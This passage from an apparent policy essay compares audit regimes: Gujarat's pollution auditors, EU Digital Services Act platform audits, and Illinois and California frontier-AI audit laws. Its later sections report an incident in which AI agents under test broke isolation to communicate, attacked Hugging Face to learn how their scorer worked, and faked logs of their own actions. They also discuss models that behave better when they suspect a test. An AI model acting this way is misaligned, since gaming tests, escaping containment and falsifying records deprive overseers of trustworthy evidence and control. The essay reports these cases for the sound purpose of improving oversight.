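These studies mostly observed existing markets, so they cannot rule out other explanations as well as the Gujarat experiment could. For example, a supplier might have fewer violations on a second visit because it fixed some after the first. But the studies cover very different industries, and their findings are mostly consistent. The evidence is more mixed on rotation, the practice of making clients change auditors regularly. A new auditor may notice what the last one missed but also has to learn how the client works. Gujarat required rotation throughout, but auditors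 still filed false reports.

### What carries over to software

The same conflict of interest should arise in algorithmic audits, because it comes from the contract and has little to do with what the auditor measures. A city could copy the Gujarat rules for hiring tools fairly easily. It could charge every vendor a fee, assign the auditors itself and have a second auditor recalculate a fifth of the impact ratios from the original records.

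Repeat measurements are harder to arrange when software is audited without a numerical standard. Gujarat's limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two teams could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. If two auditors disagree about whether a social network has properly assessed its effect on elections, no instrument can show which is right. Paying auditors to agree might then reward each for guessing what the other will write.

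Software also changes more quickly than a boiler, so a second test may give a different result even if the auditor reported the first one honestly. A company might also treat an auditor's test differently from ordinary use. Factory managers could do something similar, because auditors announced their visits and a manager could turn on the pollution controls for the day. The unannounced repeat readings reduced this problem in Gujarat, and surprise tests could help with software too, if the company cannot recognise them.

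Random assignment might also be more expensive, because each new auditor would need a long time to learn how a large platform works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients, such as companies with large accounts. There may also be too few qualified firms. In Gujarat, 42 firms conducted audits in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer could audit a large social network, and many of those would have other business with it.

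### Europe's yearly platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has created the largest system of compulsory audits that covers recommendation algorithms. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population, or 45 million people, use each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and children. In August 2026, the European Commission made ChatGPT subject to these rules as a search engine. It has until the end of December to comply with them (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*).

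Each service must hire an independent auditor at least once a year and pay for the audit. The auditor can't sell the company other services related to the audited subjects in the 12 months before or after the audit. The fee can't depend on the result, and the same auditor can serve for no more than ten years in a row. These rules address some of the problems in other industries, but the audited company still chooses and pays the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system.

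| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | EU platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Factory | Researchers, at random | Platform |
| Who pays | Factory | Central fund | Platform |
| Routine repeat tests | None | 20% of readings | None |
| Standard | Numerical limits | Numerical limits | Mostly broad legal duties |

The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor who lacks the evidence to give an opinion can issue a disclaimer instead. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend improvements. The platform then has a month to produce an "audit implementation report" that explains what it will do. It can reject a recommendation, but it has to give reasons and describe any alternative measures. It must publish the audit report and the implementation report, although it can remove confidential information.

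This goes further than New York's law on hiring tools, which does not require employers to respond to a bad result. In Bovens's terms, the platform has to explain its conduct, and the Commission can judge the explanation and impose consequences.

### Three rounds of reports

Platforms published the first audits in November 2024. The accounting firm KPMG, which conducts some of these audits, counted adverse or qualified overall results for 18 of the 19 services. Each audit covers many separate duties, and one failure can be enough to make the overall result adverse or qualified, so the count is not strong evidence of tough auditing.

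The auditors were much less critical on the central duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports and found that most opinions on these duties were positive or positive with comments. Only X received negative opinions, and the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion.

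Many of the recommendations concerned paperwork, and a platform can follow such advice without making its service safer. For example, platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had an assessment.

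X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had assessed the risks from data separately, but did not produce that assessment. X also had a policy of leaving some borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a way to reduce risk, although leaving the posts up could also create risk.

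X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It pointed out that the Commission was already investigating it, that the law was unclear, and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the first two rounds. Companies can have good reasons to change, and Albert notes that some EU laws require it. But BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold opinions in many cases where the Commission is investigating, so X could expect a less damaging report from BDO. In the Gujarat experiment, a factory could not replace an auditor who reported too much pollution.

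The industry group argues that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. That is a reason for an auditor to state the limits of its evidence, but not to withhold an opinion. FTI reached conclusions about X while the Commission was investigating. Albert suspects that auditors also worry about their legal position if the Commission later contradicts them. When auditors withhold an opinion, the public gets no independent view on the duties where the regulator most doubts compliance.

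The second round, in November 2025, covered 23 services. KPMG reported that auditors issued the most negative opinions on content moderation duties. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, compared the platforms' first two sets of risk assessments and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they dealt with threats to elections and public debate. That finding concerns the platforms' own reports, which the audits were partly meant to improve.

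Some reports in the third set had not appeared by early December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, write that FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rated the site non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected this reasoning. Pornhub's concerns may be genuine, but only the Commission or a court can overrule it, not the auditor.

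Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Meta says it has "fully integrated" them. Snapchat added new risks to its assessment, such as criminals recruiting children. This is the clearest change between the rounds, and it seems to have come more from the guidelines than from the audits. The guidelines should also help auditors by giving them something more specific to check.

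### How accounting firms audit an algorithm

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG conducted 17 of the first 19 audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* examined EY's reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's report on TikTok. The auditors followed a general professional standard and used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing staff and repeating a procedure to see if it works. These methods work better on accounts than on algorithms that keep learning.

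For example, the DSA bans platforms from using personal profiles to target adverts at anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. The auditors checked this in very different ways:

- EY wrote that YouTube sorted adults from children "with reasonable accuracy", but published no error rate or description of the test.
- For Facebook and Instagram, EY took a user's age to be whatever the user had stated. A 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult.

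Meta had stopped showing adverts to users it identified as minors. This works for children who give their real age, but defining minors this way made the ban easy to meet without protecting children who lie about it. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also points out that platforms defined some of the benchmarks used to judge them. A platform that sets its own benchmark could pass even a strict audit, just as a factory could if it chose its own pollution limit.

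The DSA also bans adverts that use profiles based on sensitive information, such as health or political opinions. KPMG tested whether TikTok's system blocked adverts containing forbidden keywords. That test would not show whether an advertiser could reach much the same people by targeting their behaviour instead.

*Beyond the Checkbox* found that auditors who admitted they could not test something tended to give worse opinions, while vague claims of success led to positive ones. If this is typical, a platform has another reason to prefer a less thorough auditor. But the study covers only the public versions of four reports from two firms, and the confidential versions may describe better tests.

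As an alternative, the study proposes using sock puppets, such as fake accounts for teenagers with different interests, to check whether platforms obey the ban on targeting adverts at children. A second auditor could repeat the test, as in Gujarat. Earlier research shows why auditors should observe a platform as well as ask it how it works. For 34% of the videos shown to some test accounts, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for the recommendation, although those accounts had never commented on anything.

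### The Commission's investigations and fines

The Commission can itself investigate a platform. It demands information, publishes preliminary findings, lets the platform reply, and then makes a final decision. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to make changes. A platform can avoid a fine by making binding commitments.

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025. It fined X €120 million for the misleading design of its paid blue checkmarks, its poor archive of adverts and its obstruction of researchers who wanted data. The Commission had not yet decided on the systemic risks that FTI had criticised. X has challenged the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will support the challenge.

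Scott (2026) reports in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that fines under the DSA now total €870 million. AliExpress received the largest, €550 million, in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products. Temu, another Chinese marketplace, was fined €200 million.

Auditors had declined to judge several of the companies the Commission has since acted against. AliExpress's first auditor gave no opinion on systemic risk. KPMG gave no opinion on whether TikTok met its general duty to protect children, because the Commission was already investigating. In July 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of failing to meet safety standards for minors (MediaPost, *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026).

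Meta's case suggests that the yearly reports can achieve little. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced that Meta had probably failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Millions of these adverts had appeared billions of times in the EU, and some used AI-generated images of public figures to promote fake investments. The Commission wrote that the risk had "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still reply, and the Commission may change its finding.

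If the finding is correct, Meta identified a serious problem and described it every year without solving it. EY's first audit gave no opinion on whether Meta was assessing and reducing such risks properly. The sources the Commission lists are public evidence, Meta's answers, and complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. It does not mention the audits, though the public evidence may include them.

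The Commission's investigations can't replace a good yearly audit, because they are slow and cover only a few subjects at a time. The case against Meta began in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding on scam adverts. Investigating American companies also causes political problems, as the US government's support for X shows. An auditor could in principle have reported the problem with scam adverts in 2024. But a platform faces few consequences for ignoring an auditor, and would find it much harder to ignore a fine of hundreds of millions of euros.

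### The case against relying on audits

The best-known general critique is *The Audit Society* (1997) by Michael Power, a British professor of accounting. Power described an "audit explosion" in the 1980s and 1990s, when British governments extended auditing to hospitals, universities and many other bodies. Auditors could not judge all this specialised work, so they checked whether each organisation had a system for controlling its own quality. Organisations then produced the records that auditors wanted to see. Power argued that audits can become rituals that reassure people without improving the work, and that people usually respond to a failed audit by asking for more auditing.

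The first DSA audits fit this description well, since auditors mostly checked whether platforms had procedures for managing risk. Gujarat's old system fits it even better, because factories bought reports that the regulator hardly used. But the experiment shows that auditing does not have to work this way. Under different rules, the same firms gave the regulator much more accurate information, and the dirtiest factories reduced their pollution. Power's critique is therefore strongest where nobody can compare the audit with the thing it describes. A second auditor could make that comparison for targeted adverts, but it may never be possible for a platform's effect on democracy, so an auditor's approval should carry less weight there.

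In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warn that a poorly designed audit can distract from or even excuse the harm it was meant to prevent. They want the law to specify who conducts an audit, what it covers, what it is for and which standards apply.

Raji and colleagues surveyed established audit systems in other industries, including nursing homes, toys and organic food, and found that nearly all had specific standards. Whenever the audited company chose and paid the auditor, the auditor needed official accreditation. Algorithmic audits often lack both specific standards and accredited auditors. Raji and colleagues conclude that an external audit may be no better than an internal one if the company picks the auditor, limits the scope and access, and has few duties after the audit.

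Better rules on who pays would not prevent every kind of audit washing, because a company can also use a true result misleadingly. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from photographs it collected online, claimed the system was "100% accurate" for all demographic groups under a test method attributed to the ACLU. Even if true, this claim would not answer the complaint that the company had used people's faces without permission. An honest auditor cannot stop such advertising, but publishing the full report, including its scope, makes it easier to expose.

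The AI Now Institute, an American research group, goes further in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023). It argues that audits place the burden of finding harm on people with few resources, strengthen the technology companies that shape them, and distract from stronger measures, such as banning a harmful practice.

Good evidence supports the point about the burden. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its adverts, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Complaints systems can also favour people who already find it easy to be heard. In one study, residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems with their streets. In Olken's study, villagers asked to monitor road builders also achieved little on average.

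Raji and colleagues would give outsiders more support. They suggest a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, with extra effort to reach people who rarely complain. Regulators could use the reports to decide what to audit. A public fund or regulator would choose and pay the auditors, and an oversight board would inspect their work. The United States created a board like this for financial auditors in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. One study found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. These proposals would shift much of the cost away from unpaid outsiders, but someone would still have to keep the companies from controlling the board.

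Whether audits displace stronger measures is harder to test, because nobody knows which laws Europe would have passed without them. The DSA requires audits but also bans profile-based adverts for children outright, and the audits have not stopped the Commission from imposing large fines. So far, enforcement has mostly displaced audits instead, with auditors withdrawing their opinions because of the Commission's investigations.

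AI Now's concern still applies to the scam adverts. The Commission now suggests, among other remedies, that Meta verify who its advertisers are. A law requiring this would not have depended on four years of risk assessments. Where lawmakers already know which practice they want to stop or require, a direct rule is probably better than auditing how the company manages the risk. Audits are more useful where the harm is uncertain or differs between platforms. Raji and colleagues, who want to improve audits, also think audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable for their algorithms.

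On 4 December 2026 the Commission invited comments on how well the DSA has worked, for a review due by November 2027. It could propose changing the EU's system so that a public body assigns the auditors and has others repeat some of their tests. Collecting the money for this should not be difficult, because the largest platforms already pay the Commission a yearly fee for supervising them.

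## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to hire an auditor every year, much as the EU does with large online platforms. California requires these developers to publish safety rules and follow them, and is setting up a voluntary system for approving auditors. In both states, the developers write most of the rules themselves.

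### What developers publish in California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework covers ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new model, the company also publishes summaries of its risk assessments, often in a system card.

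The law does not specify how dangerous a model has to be before the company must hold it back, and it does not require any outside testing. A framework saying that the company rarely uses outside evaluators would presumably be legal. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

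The best defence of this approach is in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Regulating AI too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report therefore favours letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. (One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.) SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims, since its information comes from company documents, incident reports and whistleblowers.

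### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Its framework rules closely follow California's.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using over 10²⁶ calculations. The computation threshold measures the amount of training rather than the model's abilities, so a company that achieves the same abilities with less computing power could avoid the audit. California's legislature saw a similar gap in its own law, finding that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, according to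 AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, the same arrangement under which auditors in Gujarat filed false reports. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules resemble the EU's.

The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary", including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The access clause does not mention testing the models or interviewing staff, so an auditor may have to negotiate for either.

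The auditor's report covers whether the developer "substantially complied", any important failures and the quality of its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If these officials ask to see the report, the developer can still redact trade secrets and security details. But the law exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some.

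A bad report does not trigger a penalty. The Attorney General can sue a developer that skips the audit, misleads the public or breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law does not let members of the public sue.

### California's system for approving auditors

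California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026. He said recent incidents had reinforced the need for safeguards, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The bill, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply. No developer has to hire one. If a developer is audited and later sued over harm from its AI, the court may treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive.

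Earlier drafts of the bill went further. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that one version would have had a state commission develop audit standards. Another would have presumed, in injury lawsuits, that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The presumption would have given developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so dropping it was probably wise. But without the commission, the state will depend more on standards written by auditors, companies and professional bodies.

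The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not audit their own work, and the public can report them for misconduct. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bars them only during the audit.

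AB 1405 also requires auditors to list anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, and any important gaps in their access. Publishing this information would make it harder for a company to present a narrow audit as a broad one, but the report goes to the company and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

| | SB 53 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) |
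|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Developer | Mostly the developer | Verification organisations propose their methods | Industry bodies, plus the client's own safety rules |
| What the auditor sees | No audit required | "Materials reasonably necessary" | Not specified | Not specified, but the auditor must report gaps |
| What the public sees | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Summary and redacted audit report | Criteria for choosing verification organisations | Register of auditors |
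| What follows a bad result | No audit, but fines for violations | Possible lawsuit by the Attorney General | Nothing automatic | Suggested fixes, where appropriate |

Illinois has no equivalent of California's AB 1405. A column in CPA Practice Advisor, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the state requires an audit by a profession with no licence, registry or disciplinary board. California's register could become a model, but California may not open it until a year after the Illinois rule takes effect.

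### Promises as the standard

Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that substantially helps amateurs make a biological weapon, and another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". Both then release models that give such help. The first has violated its framework and may be fined, while the second can pass its audit by showing that it discussed safeguards. These laws therefore give developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

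A developer can also revise its framework to weaken a promise that has become inconvenient. It must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for judging the justification.

The Illinois audit extends somewhat beyond the framework because it covers the whole section of the law that contains the framework rules. That section also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a company's system card described a model as low-risk while its internal tests suggested otherwise, an auditor could report a violation even if the framework was vague.

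An auditor can therefore find that a developer broke its promises or misled the public. But if the developer honestly describes a reckless policy and follows it, the law gives the auditor little basis for a negative finding. AstraZeneca's auditors were similarly limited because they measured the company against principles its own board had adopted.

Publication may counteract some of this by letting customers, journalists and legislators compare companies' frameworks, but it puts pressure only on developers that care how they compare.

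### METR's six days at OpenAI

No Illinois audit has taken place yet, and the best recent example of outsiders examining a frontier developer was voluntary. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI then let METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigate.

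METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

OpenAI defined the period under investigation. The investigation did not cover related incidents before or after the attack, OpenAI's own inquiry, or OpenAI's plans to fix the problem. METR could describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the report.

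Within that scope, METR had good access. It received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. When METR noted in a draft that its data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided more complete data.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been assigned tasks that were accidentally impossible, and were looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

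The agents researched how to fake or delete records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakes. The fakes were all small, but the finding matters especially to future auditors because auditors usually treat logs as more reliable than anyone's account of events. With agents like these, auditors may need to check the logs against records the agents can't reach.

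The investigation had other weaknesses, most of which METR pointed out itself. Its data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had more than 100.

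METR also acknowledged that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions and states that OpenAI removed nothing important to them except where the report notes it. Refusing payment reduces an evaluator's incentive to please a company, but does not eliminate it if the evaluator needs to be invited back.

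A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US board that investigates plane crashes, and thought the law might have to require this after serious incidents. METR has also called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these investigations could take weeks or months and would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work.

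### What happened after the investigation

OpenAI published its own report on the incident, but METR did not see it beforehand or check its claims. There is therefore no independent account of whether OpenAI's changes have made another such attack less likely.

It is unclear whether Illinois's law would have required OpenAI to report an attack like this one. Losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring is reportable only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could argue that faking a few log entries in a hacking test falls well short of that. An auditor could still examine how OpenAI had managed the risks of using models internally, which is one of the ten subjects in the framework,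 but audits are yearly, so this might not happen until many months later.

### Staff who talk to evaluators

METR's team depended on OpenAI employees to answer questions and collect data. A company can legitimately bar employees from sharing secrets, even with an evaluator it invited, but an evaluator who gets only official answers will learn less.

Illinois's law protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but it does not list outside auditors among the recipients. The state could add them, and require developers to tell staff in writing what they may discuss with auditors.

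### Models that suspect a test

Auditors must also consider whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that an automatic scorer would grade their work. According to METR, they researched how to fake their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found the answer. A model that suspects it is in a safety test could similarly behave the way it thinks the testers want.

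This could badly distort the results. Let s be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, a its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and b its rate when it does not:

overall rate of misbehaviour = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects it is being tested and 20% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the auditor measures a rate of 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% = 1.8%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of cases in ordinary use, the rate is 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 20% = 18.1%, about ten times as high.

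If the auditor looked only at the cases in which the model voiced no suspicion, a test with 500 cases would leave just 20. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, its true rate of misbehaviour when unsuspicious could be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The model might also have been suspicious in some of these cases without writing it down.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, in which case a equals b and the measured rate is accurate. But the auditor cannot assume this without evidence of how the model behaves when it is not suspicious.

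Unannounced visits helped in auditing factories in Gujarat, but an AI model may recognise that a situation is artificial even if no one announces a test. Records of ordinary use are probably better evidence, if the auditor can get them and the model hasn't tampered with them.

### Whether audits can keep up

There is reason for optimism because much of an audit concerns the company rather than its models. An auditor can find out whether the developer ran the tests it promised, who approved a release, and whether anyone overruled the safety team. The answers do not depend on whether a model can detect that it is being tested, and the questions stay much the same when a new model comes out.

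AI can also help auditors work faster. METR's three investigators used it to go through more material in a few weeks than they could have read themselves. However, an auditor who uses the developer's own models depends on the developer in yet another way. Audit firms could reduce this dependence by using another company's models and checking a sample by hand.

The timetable is a reason for pessimism. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and a yearly audit may cover several models that the developer has already replaced. METR expects that fully investigating a single incident could take months, while an Illinois auditor has to assess a whole company every year. *Trust but Verify* warns that AI may come to automate AI research completely, which could speed up development further, and concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

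Auditors can probably keep up with how a company makes decisions, but they will find it much harder to establish how its newest model will behave. Illinois could help by requiring an additional audit after a serious incident or before a major release.

The industry has not yet accepted even the current version of the law. Miller (2026) reported in *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* that technology lobbyists thought it was unclear how the law would work and planned to seek changes before it took effect. More audit laws may still follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

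### Proposals in Congress

A bipartisan discussion draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026). This would address the complaint that Illinois requires audits by an unlicensed profession, but developers would still hire their own auditors.

Three later proposals rely more on the government itself. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

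- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms that their models cause unintentionally.

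None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws. Illinois's law already lets a developer comply by meeting federal rules that the state has accepted as equivalent, including on independent audits.

Evaluators inside the companies would have the continuous access that METR lacked, and they would not need an invitation to return. But they could grow too close to the staff they work with, or hope to be hired by the company. The government would have to compete with developers to recruit people with the same rare skills. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start.
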